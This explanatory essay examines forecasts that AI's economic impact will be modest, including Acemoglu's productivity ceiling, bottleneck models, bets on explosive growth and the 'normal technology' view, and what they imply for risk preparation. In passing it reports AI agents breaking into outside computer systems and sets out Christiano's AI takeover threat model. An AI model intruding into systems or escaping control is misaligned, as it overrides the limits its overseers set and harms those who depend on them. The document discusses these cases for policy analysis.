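# Claims that AI's effects will be modest, and how they affect preparation for its risks

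## What is being claimed, and what preparation means

Economists, AI companies, officials and commentators disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world, and how soon. Some expect its effects to be small, slow or manageable, while others expect rapid disruption or catastrophe. Governments and companies meanwhile have to decide how much to spend, and what to forbid, to prepare for possible harms.

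Two forecasts from 2026 show how wide the disagreement is. In June, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2024, estimated that AI would probably raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy produces, by about 0.55% over ten years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). In November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, began a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and that people who tried to stop them would fare like a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

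Acemoglu's and Christiano's numbers could both be right, because Acemoglu's is about output over ten years and Christiano's is about who has control within three. An AI system could escape human control before it had affected any productivity statistic. Acemoglu himself thinks today's systems are dangerous enough that people should restrict where they use them.

### Growth, productivity and diffusion

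Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly rate of increase, usually adjusted for inflation. Output can grow because people work more, because firms buy more equipment, or because the same people and equipment produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises only in the last case. A new technology can raise GDP by more than it raises TFP, because firms invest to use it. Lichtenberg gives Acemoglu's GDP figure as 1% or 1.5%.

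Growth rates are easy to misjudge because they compound. After T years of growth at a yearly rate g, output is (1 + g)^T times its starting level. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas therefore suggest choosing a future level of output first and working back to the rate. They calculate in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich in 15 years takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make us a hundred times as rich. At 2%, roughly the current rate, output rises by about 35% in 15 years.

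Estimates are also easy to misread when they cover different periods. On December 4, 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Acemoglu's 0.55% is about a tenth of the top of that range, because it is the total for a decade, while 0.6 points a year compounds to about 6%. The comparison is rough, since Acemoglu's figure is for TFP specifically. Economists using the same formula have estimated ten-year gains of 0.66% and 6.8%, depending on their inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

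An economic ceiling is a model's result used as an upper limit on how much AI can affect output or productivity. In addition to the range the model reports, there is model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model's assumptions are right. The OECD's estimate is also a conditional forecast, because it depends on people coming to use AI more widely and intensively.

That condition concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms and institutions. According to the OECD, fewer than 10% of individuals use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise their work around it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and the effect on aggregate productivity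 appears small so far. They finished most of the analysis in June. Even complete diffusion would leave bottlenecks, the tasks or inputs that AI does not speed up. If finding a candidate drug takes two years and testing it takes eight, an AI that finds candidates instantly shortens the whole process only from ten years to eight.

### Three claims in one phrase

"AI's impact will be modest" can mean any of the following:

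- AI's capabilities will stay limited.
- Its economic effects will be small, or slow to arrive.
- Its dangers will be small.

Capability here means what an AI system can do when tested, regardless of how many people use it. As of December 2026, the best systems write software, work through long tasks as agents (programs that act through tools with little supervision), find serious security flaws in widely used code and solve mathematical problems that people had long failed to solve. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a paper on how people talk about AI, listed examples of most of these in June. In September, Moll and Imas pointed to OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The systems' abilities are uneven, and the gaps are hard to predict from human skills.

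Moll and Imas accept all of this and believe that an explosion in capabilities is under way, but they still expect moderate growth. They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because it would simultaneously require fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the goods that get automated, buyers for the extra output, no cyber incidents that destroy much of the value, and AI that automates research itself. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Growth of 4–5% is modest compared with the 10–15% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could bring, but it would be more than twice today's rate. Acemoglu also distinguishes capability from results. In slides for a World Bank talk in May, *Not All Is Well with AI*, Acemoglu (2026)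 contrasts the "breakneck pace" of development with mixed evidence on productivity. AI can also add to growth even if the systems later disappoint, because data centres count towards GDP while firms build them. The OECD credits the AI investment boom with some of this year's growth.

A small economic effect can also go with a serious danger. The same OECD outlook that estimated 0.2 to 0.6 points also estimated that one severe AI failure in the United States, such as an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure, could cost between $11 billion and $85 billion, as 冯 (2026) reported in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Even $85 billion is well under 1% of a year's US output, so such an event might barely change a growth forecast. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects large effects without large dangers, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats technology-driven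 growth as the source of everything good and caution as an obstacle. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, use it as their model text for the movement that wants AI development to accelerate.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to become very capable but its dangers to stay manageable. He argues that people will have personal AI assistants at least as smart as any attacker, and that these will screen out manipulation much as a spam filter does. He also argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that knowledge spreads too fast for one actor to keep a decisive lead. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs this argument from a podcast interview.

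Acemoglu holds nearly the reverse. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems, he argued in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) that such behaviour may come from training that rewards a system for meeting targets nobody can fully specify. On this view AI is brittle, and more likely to malfunction the more people demand of it. According to his fellow economist Joshua Gans, in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Acemoglu's remedy is to confine AI to safe domains. Gans replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is the traditional worry of AI safety researchers. That seems right, but limited capability does not imply limited danger, because a system can damage something people depend on without outthinking them.

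### Reassurance and alarm as messages

People also use forecasts to argue for or against policies. A reassurance narrative is a public claim that AI's effects will be modest, gradual or manageable. An alarm narrative is a public claim that they will be fast, severe or catastrophic. Either may be true or false, and the person making it may or may not believe it.

These definitions draw on research on "sociotechnical imaginaries", the shared visions of a technology's future that shape what institutions fund and regulate. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts: one from a group that warns of human extinction, Andreessen's manifesto, and one from a group concerned with present harms such as surveillance and bias. They argue that each vision makes some policies look natural and others pointless. For instance, belief in a coming catastrophe favours central control, while belief in inevitable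 progress favours deregulation. Because the study covers only one text per camp, it can show how the arguments fit together but not how many officials acted on them.

Calling a claim reassuring describes its likely effect on an audience, not whether it is correct. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is benign is being reassuring, and is usually right. People with a motive for making a claim may also be right, whether they are a company that profits from calm or a campaigner who raises money from fear. Motive is a reason to check a claim more closely against the evidence.

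That evidence is mostly about the future. Koçak and colleagues used a set of language models to break 1,943 conclusions from Lex Fridman's interview podcast into their premises. Opposing speakers rarely disagreed about current facts, and on human extinction and jobs they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

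The researchers also paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions to see whether they contradicted each other, which bears on the word "modest". 82% of the pairs about extinction did, compared with 37% of the pairs about jobs, so in most of the pairs about jobs one person could have held both views consistently. The guests on one podcast are an odd sample and language models did the sorting, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between them is large enough to take seriously.

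### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, designed the VET framework to help the public judge such messages. VET stands for valence (whether a speaker thinks AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well the speaker thinks it works) and trajectory (how fast the speaker expects it to improve, spread and have effects). Morris uses them to identify four narratives common in the United States.

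| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hype | positive | strong | fast |
| Doom | negative | strong | fast |
| Denial | negative | weak | slow |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow |

The framework shows clearly that two people can share a low opinion of AI for opposite reasons. It fits the present subject less well because it has no separate category for reassurance. Denial is reassuring about capability, normalcy about speed, and hype about danger. Denial can also be alarming. Morris notes that in many such accounts, AI is ineffective but people will adopt it too quickly and do harm with it.

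Valence also cannot be used as an estimate of danger, because it includes attitudes to privacy, capitalism and the technology industry as well as expected harms. Someone can expect great benefits from AI and still fear a disaster. Morris cites essays by Amodei and by OpenAI's Sam Altman as examples of hype, but lists both men among the signatories of the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

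Finally, trajectory lumps together technical progress, adoption and impact, which Moll and Imas separate. Morris draws the framework as a two-by-two grid that puts effectiveness and trajectory on one axis because the two are correlated, but acknowledges that normalcy is an exception.

The exception matters because normalcy is the narrative Morris connects most directly with preparation. Morris worries that it makes people complacent by leading them to overestimate how much time they have to adapt, and cites AI's successes in mathematics and in finding security flaws, along with layoffs and slower junior hiring in software. The layoffs and slower hiring are evidence about economic impact, but a defender of normalcy could accept all the mathematical results, which are evidence about capability. Morris also doesn't test whether people who hear the message prepare less. The label fits its main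 example only loosely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", and they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

### Two kinds of preparedness

Preparation means putting measures in place before harm occurs: monitoring, testing, legal powers, emergency plans, safety nets and technical safeguards. How much preparation is enough depends on the harm.

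Preparation for economic disruption includes timely data on jobs and wages, retraining, unemployment insurance and plans for replacing lost income or tax revenue. According to Xinhua, the OECD found no evidence so far that AI adoption has reduced overall employment, but it still advised policymakers to be ready to support workers who have to change jobs. Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will displace people on a huge scale soon, told Fortune that revolutions have followed where 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find work.

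Preparation for accidents, misuse and loss of control is quite different. In an accident, a system does harm that nobody intended. In misuse, a person directs it to do harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop it. The measures include testing systems before release, containing them during training, protecting their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and giving someone the authority and the means to halt a project. Christiano said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the leading companies' security is inadequate and that their risk assessment is probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. He put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%.

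Slow diffusion allows more time for only some of this work. If firms take a decade to reorganise around AI, a labour ministry can watch the employment figures and adjust. A laboratory doesn't get that extra time because, on Christiano's account, even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be beyond people's power to control before it had any customers. Some problems don't fit neatly into either category. The economist Roger Myerson fears that the same productivity gains could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions, which neither retraining schemes nor secure data centres would prevent. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) proposes addressing this partly by strengthening the local foundations of those institutions.

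Preparation also has drawbacks. Gans objects that restrictions on AI's use would have prevented most of the uses people now value, and would let only a few people experiment. He would rather let people try things and deal with the harms afterwards, as societies do with human failings. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure allows no second chance. Gans's approach is reasonable for a faulty product or a lost job, where somebody can compensate the victims and fix the cause, but safeguards against a takeover of the kind Christiano describes would have to be in place beforehand.

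## Economic models that put a ceiling on AI's effect

Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.55% goes back to a calculation he made two years earlier in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the gains in speed that people got from AI in experiments by his estimate of the share of the US economy made up of similar tasks. He concluded that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

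Acemoglu accepts experiments in which AI saved people up to 40% of their time, but his estimate is small because he applies those savings to a small part of what people pay for. Most spending goes on things like housing, care, transport and food. Anyone who expects a bigger gain can easily challenge the calculation by pointing to the number they think is wrong.

### From single tasks to the whole economy

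Acemoglu treats the economy as a long list of tasks that either people or machines perform. To add up improvements across the list he uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to the theorem, the gain in TFP is the sum, over all tasks, of

(the task's share of GDP) × (the proportional improvement in that task).

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10%, total factor productivity rises by 0.2% under Hulten's theorem. Workers and money will also move between tasks once bookkeeping gets cheaper. The theorem leaves this out because an extra hour of work is worth about the same everywhere in a competitive economy, so moving an hour from one task to another gains almost nothing. The theorem holds for small improvements in competitive markets where doubling every input doubles output.

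Acemoglu therefore needed the share of GDP that AI will affect within ten years and the average saving in the affected tasks. He built the share from two estimates. Eloundou and colleagues had used OpenAI's model GPT-4 to judge how much of each of about 19,000 work tasks AI and the software built around it could eventually do. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if the answer was more than half, weighted occupations by their total wages, and arrived at 20% of the economy. But firms won't automate a task if doing so costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that within ten years firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied the same percentage to every kind of AI.

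For the saving, he averaged the results of two experiments. Professionals who had ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster, and customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved queries 14% faster. The average, 27%, is a saving in labour costs only. Labour accounts for 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is smaller. The whole calculation is:

- Share of GDP affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%
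- Overall cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%
- TFP gain over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The lower figure of 0.53% comes from splitting the affected tasks into easy and hard ones. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg, success is simple to observe and follows from a simple rule. A hard task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, depends heavily on context, and often there is no reliable record of who got it right. Acemoglu argues that AI would have to learn hard tasks by copying people, and would end up about as good as the average person. He classed 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumed that AI would save 7% of labour costs in the rest. There was almost no evidence on hard tasks, so the 7% is a guess, set at half the saving in the customer service experiment.

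With investment included, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade if the capital stock grows in line with productivity, and by 1.4% to 1.56% with a large investment boom. He warns against treating the extra GDP from a boom as a benefit, since people have to give up consumption to pay for the investment.

### Which number matters most

Of these inputs, the 23% has the weakest evidence. Acemoglu acknowledges that applying a figure for computer vision to chatbots is "not an innocuous step", and says he had no other source. The 20% depends on one language model's estimates of what future software could do. The 27% comes from real experiments, but the participants used early tools, and the writing tasks were designed to take only 20 to 30 minutes. Acemoglu also left out changes in quality, although the people who wrote with ChatGPT worked faster and produced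 better writing.

Usage data point to larger time savings. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated from 100,000 conversations that Claude cut the time its users' tasks took by about 80%. That figure is probably too high, because it relies on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would have taken without help and omits the time people spent checking the results. It is still useful for testing how much a model's estimate of AI's effect depends on the time saving it assumes.

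The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay at Acemoglu's values. The last row changes two at once.

| Change | Share of GDP affected | Overall cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Include a programming experiment with a 56% time saving | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| Labour saving of 80% | 4.6% | 42.8% | 2.0% |
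| Labour saving of 100% | 4.6% | 53.5% | 2.5% |
| 30% of exposed tasks profitable | 6% | 14.4% | 0.87% |
| All exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 40% of the economy exposed | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| All exposed tasks profitable, labour saving of 80% | 20% | 42.8% | 8.6% |

Acemoglu tried the figure from the programming experiment and the 30%, which corresponds to costs falling by 10% a year. He concluded that only a change in the share of tasks affected would make a sizeable difference. That isn't quite right, because an 80% saving triples the result, but the share does set the ceiling. Even if labour in the affected tasks became free, TFP would rise by only 2.5%, because those tasks make up 4.6% of GDP. The share of tasks affected could in principle rise more than twentyfold. So anyone who thinks his estimate is far too low has to believe mainly that AI will spread to far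 more of the economy, and only secondarily that it will save more time in each task.

Hulten's theorem is only approximate for an improvement as large as an 80% saving, but the error is small because so little of GDP is affected. A calculation that lets people switch between tasks as readily as Acemoglu assumes gives 2.3% instead of 2.0%.

There are also reasons to think 0.66% is too high. Reorganising a firm around a new technology is slow and expensive, and Acemoglu cites an estimate that digital technologies took at least 20 years to pay off. He also notes that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI, but that figure is from 2019 and badly out of date.

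### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu's upper bound of 0.66% applies to only some of AI's possible effects. It covers AI taking over tasks that people do now and helping people with the tasks they keep. It excludes new products and new kinds of work, faster scientific research, and improvements to work that machines already do. He also says that a complete transformation of the economy "cannot be completely ruled out" but that his paper doesn't address it.

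New products are a large omission. Much of the gain from electricity and the internet came from new things that no list of existing tasks would have included. Acemoglu agrees that such gains could exceed the cost savings. He leaves them out because they are hard to measure, because the industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and because beneficial uses may need new institutions first. Only the first reason is a limit of the method. The other two are predictions about what companies and governments will do, which could be wrong even if every number in the calculation is right.

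Acemoglu also points out that new products can add to GDP while making people worse off. One study found that students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 a month to have everyone they knew, including themselves, stop. Applying that ratio to social media, digital advertising and spending on cyberattacks and defences, he calculates that AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He calls this very speculative, but it does show that including new products wouldn't necessarily make the forecast more optimistic.

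He wrote in 2024 that large scientific advances did not seem likely to affect the economy within ten years. This is harder to assume now that AI systems solve famous mathematical problems. But a proof doesn't itself raise productivity, and a discovery made in 2027 could easily take until the late 2030s to change how firms produce things. Leaving such advances out of a ten-year forecast may still be reasonable, though the choice now needs to be justified.

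Critics also object that the estimate ignores later models. This is partly unfair, since the 20% already includes tasks that future software might be able to do. But the savings are based on tools that existed by 2023, and the calculation doesn't increase them as the tools improve.

Acemoglu argued in 2026 that better models of the present kind wouldn't be enough to produce very large gains from automation. Lichtenberg reports that he told Fortune in June that such gains would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do). In the same interview, he said that only about 5% of tasks would be profitable to automate in the near term, close to his 2024 estimate of 4.6%. He doubts that AI near that level will come soon because, in his view, current models can't sense the mood of a group or connect distant ideas, and they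 fail where human judgement is most valuable. He sees more promise in AI that lets workers offer services they couldn't before.

So his forecast of a small gain is conditional on AI staying well short of general intelligence for ten years. Acemoglu thinks this condition will probably hold, but his calculation provides no evidence for that, because it takes AI's abilities as given. He also doesn't treat a small TFP gain as a sign that AI is unimportant. In an October exchange that Gans collected, he called AI "potentially very important and transformative" and argued that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction.

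### How bottlenecks limit output

Hulten's theorem is least reliable for enormous improvements, which many AI researchers expect. Economists analyze such improvements by looking at bottlenecks.

Suppose that producing one unit of something takes ten tasks. Nine are desk tasks that take 20 hours altogether, and the tenth is physical work that takes 80 hours. If AI makes the desk tasks a hundred times faster, they take 0.2 hours, and the total falls from 100 hours to 80.2. The same workforce can then produce only about 25% more, even though nine of the ten tasks now take almost no time.

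Making the AI even better would hardly help. Making desk tasks ten times faster raises output by 22%, and making them a thousand times faster raises it by 25%. Someone who measured only the AI would see a hundredfold improvement between those two cases, even though output would rise by only about 2%. Even the 25% depends on the desk workers moving into physical work. If they can't, output doesn't rise at all, because the existing physical workers were already producing as much as they could.

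The example also shows when the argument fails. If the desk tasks took 80 hours and the physical work took 20, reducing the time for desk tasks to zero would allow five times as much output. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of about 17% a year. The ceiling depends on how much of the total cost lies in tasks that AI doesn't improve, and on whether people can do without those tasks. If robots learn to do the physical work, it will no longer limit output.

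Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a chapter on economic growth. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on things that are essential but hard to improve. As some goods become cheap and plentiful, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further progress in making them adds less to growth. Farming in rich countries, for example, became vastly more productive, and its share of the economy shrank.

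In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure the strength of these bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They split past US growth into improvements in machines, in workers and in everything else. The productivity of machines grew at least five percentage points a year faster than the other two combined. They argue that automating a task helps mainly by moving it from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. That should make automation very powerful in the long run, but each newly automated task still has to be combined with all the others.

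Jones and Tonetti's model therefore produces a slow start. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their results output is 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti label their draft "very preliminary" and warn that the numbers will change, so the dates deserve little trust. But the delay follows from how bottlenecks work, and a model like this can predict explosive growth eventually while predicting little effect over the next decade.

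### Moll and Imas on explosive growth

Moll and Imas accept far stronger claims about AI's capabilities than Acemoglu does. They still doubt that growth will soon pass 10% a year, because GDP depends on much more than what AI can do.

They begin by conceding that economic theory allows an explosion. In the standard textbook model of growth, firms combine machines with workers, and each extra machine adds less than the one before because there aren't enough people to work with it. If machines could do all the work themselves, this limit would disappear. Output would be A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each dollar of machines produces in a year. The economy would then grow at a rate of

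s × A − d,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If people reinvest 30% of output, a dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year and 5% of machines wear out, growth is 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.05 = 10% a year. None of those numbers is absurd, and technology doesn't even have to improve. Moll and Imas say that they can produce the same kind of explosion with a slightly extended version of a model that they teach to undergraduates.

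They then identify five assumptions that such models make, often without stating them.

Automation has to be fast and cover the whole economy. In the formula above, machines do everything. If they do only most things, the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck, as in the example of the ten tasks. A laboratory can release a better model in a day, but a hospital or a building firm may take years to change how it works.

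For AI to raise growth much, people also have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates. Overall growth is an average of the growth in each part of the economy, weighted by spending. If an automated industry grows by 50% a year and makes up 20% of spending, it adds ten percentage points to growth. If its prices fall so far that it makes up only 2% of spending, the same 50% adds one point. Moll and Imas list several kinds of goods that could take up the rest of spending: messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a relationship with another person, and anything that needs scarce physical inputs. Land is one such input, since more intelligence doesn't create more of it.

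Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Moll and Imas say that AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy. One difference is that workers spend their wages, while an AI system buys nothing. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI companies, who save more of it, firms may not find enough customers to justify the investment. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) observes that nearly all studies of AI and growth are about producing more, and that few ask what people will want the extra production for.

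The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the value that AI creates. Such incidents are an unusual reason to forecast moderate growth, because they are a danger. Anyone who cites Moll and Imas as evidence that AI will be safe overlooks this.

The final assumption is that AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively as well. Research has its own bottlenecks, such as experiments, clinical trials and building equipment. This assumption probably isn't strictly necessary, since the formula above gives 10% growth with no technical progress. But faster research would make the other conditions much easier to meet, for instance by producing capable robots.

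Several things would have to happen together, which is a good reason for doubt. If each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. But they aren't independent. AI that could automate research would probably also automate much of the rest of the economy, so the true chance would be higher than that multiplication suggests. Moll and Imas don't assign probabilities to the assumptions, and they say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast. Their argument is good support for "unlikely" but weaker support for "extremely unlikely", which depends on how strong the bottlenecks remain as AI improves.

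They suggest that people who expect explosive growth may be extrapolating from their own surroundings, may have a motive for believing it, or may be swayed by elegant mathematics. That may well be true of some AI researchers, whose own industry has been changed a great deal by AI. Economists can make the opposite mistake, since most of their evidence comes from technologies that couldn't replace people in nearly every task.

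*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of Moll's bet. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Measuring from the peak means that a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and three other people made similar bets with each other, for a total of $60,000 against $240,000. Imas isn't taking part.

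At those odds, the break-even chance of such growth is 20%, so the bet shows that Moll thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher, but not by how much. Moll's side of the bet is also a weaker claim than the one in the essay. If the economy grew by 12% a year, Moll would win the bet, but the essay would be wrong. Nor does the bet measure safety, because Moll's side would win if a catastrophe happened without a burst of growth beforehand.

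### Why other estimates differ

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Even the forecasts people call modest differ widely. Moll and Imas suggest a baseline of 4–5% growth, about the US rate in the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading. Ten years of growth at that rate instead of 2% would leave output 21% to 34% higher, whereas Acemoglu puts the gain in GDP at between 1% and 2%.

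The OECD's estimate of roughly 2% to 6% over a decade lies between them. It depends on wider use of AI. By Acemoglu's formula and with his cost savings, AI would have to affect about 42% of GDP, instead of 4.6%, to reach the 6% figure. With Anthropic's 80% time saving, 14% would be enough. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the top of the OECD's range requires much faster diffusion than Acemoglu expects, though no breakthrough in AI.

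The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It judged that AI could substantially affect about 40% of GDP, twice Acemoglu's share, and expected the yearly boost to peak in the early 2030s and then fade. All three estimates treat AI mainly as a way to do existing work more cheaply, and once firms have adopted a cheaper method, that method adds no further growth.

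In models with much higher results, automated work produces income that firms invest in more automation, and human labour holds back growth less and less. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reports in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in its model, GATE, may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automation of about 50–70%. The researchers were surprised that growth rose so much so early. Automating 30% of tasks can have such a large effect because bottlenecks are far weaker than in Jones and Tonetti's model.

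The results of these models depend more on their assumptions than on which economists build them. Charles Jones's work with Tonetti implies little change by 2040, but he also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's set of scenarios, in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 in the extreme case.

Governments have to choose one of these numbers for their budgets, and choosing one that is too high can do harm. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline for the first time. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS warns that the government is counting on such gains to offset policies that slow growth, such as restrictions on trade and immigration. If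 the gains don't come, those policies will cost far more than advertised.

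## The view that AI is a normal technology

Acemoglu's forecast assumes that AI stays limited, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect the economy to change slowly even if AI's capabilities keep growing. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reason from the history of technologies such as electricity and apply the argument to AI's dangers as well as its benefits. Ezra Klein called the essay "extremely influential" when he interviewed Narayanan for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

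Calling AI "normal" means treating it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs. It doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor, as Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity shows. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said, "We're not AI skeptics." In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They chose "normal" to contrast their view with predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

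Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call slow change the median outcome, which allows for both faster and slower change, but they don't say how likely either is. Someone who accepts their median still has to decide how much to prepare for faster change.

### From a laboratory result to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into stages and argue that a different factor limits the speed of each. The table is based on slides for a World Bank talk that Narayanan adapted from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

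| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps people | The gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and norms |

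Their argument relies least on the limit to methods. They point out that researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades, and they suspect the field is again too attached to one approach. But they expect slow effects even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. For the same reason, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they told readers not to find their view more convincing because of it, or less convincing after the next breakthrough.

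At the product stage, a system may be able to do a task, but not reliably. If an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors have since proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Because a small improvement per step can suddenly make an unusable agent useful, this limit could ease faster than the others.

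Tests can overstate how well a system will work in practice. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers also can't let a system learn by trial and error at full speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

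Adoption takes longer still, because people may not start using a product as soon as it is released. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 cases in which software predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and workforce before it saved them much.

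All of this explains well why AI's benefits arrive slowly. Extending the explanation to AI's risks requires another premise, which is explicit in the guide: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed."

### Intelligence, power and control

Many warnings about AI assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people owe their power more to knowledge and tools than to their brains, which have barely changed since prehistory. They regard AI as another such tool, so they compare AI alone with people who use AI. On that comparison, they see few tasks in which AI would far outperform people. Chess is an exception because it depends heavily on speed of calculation.

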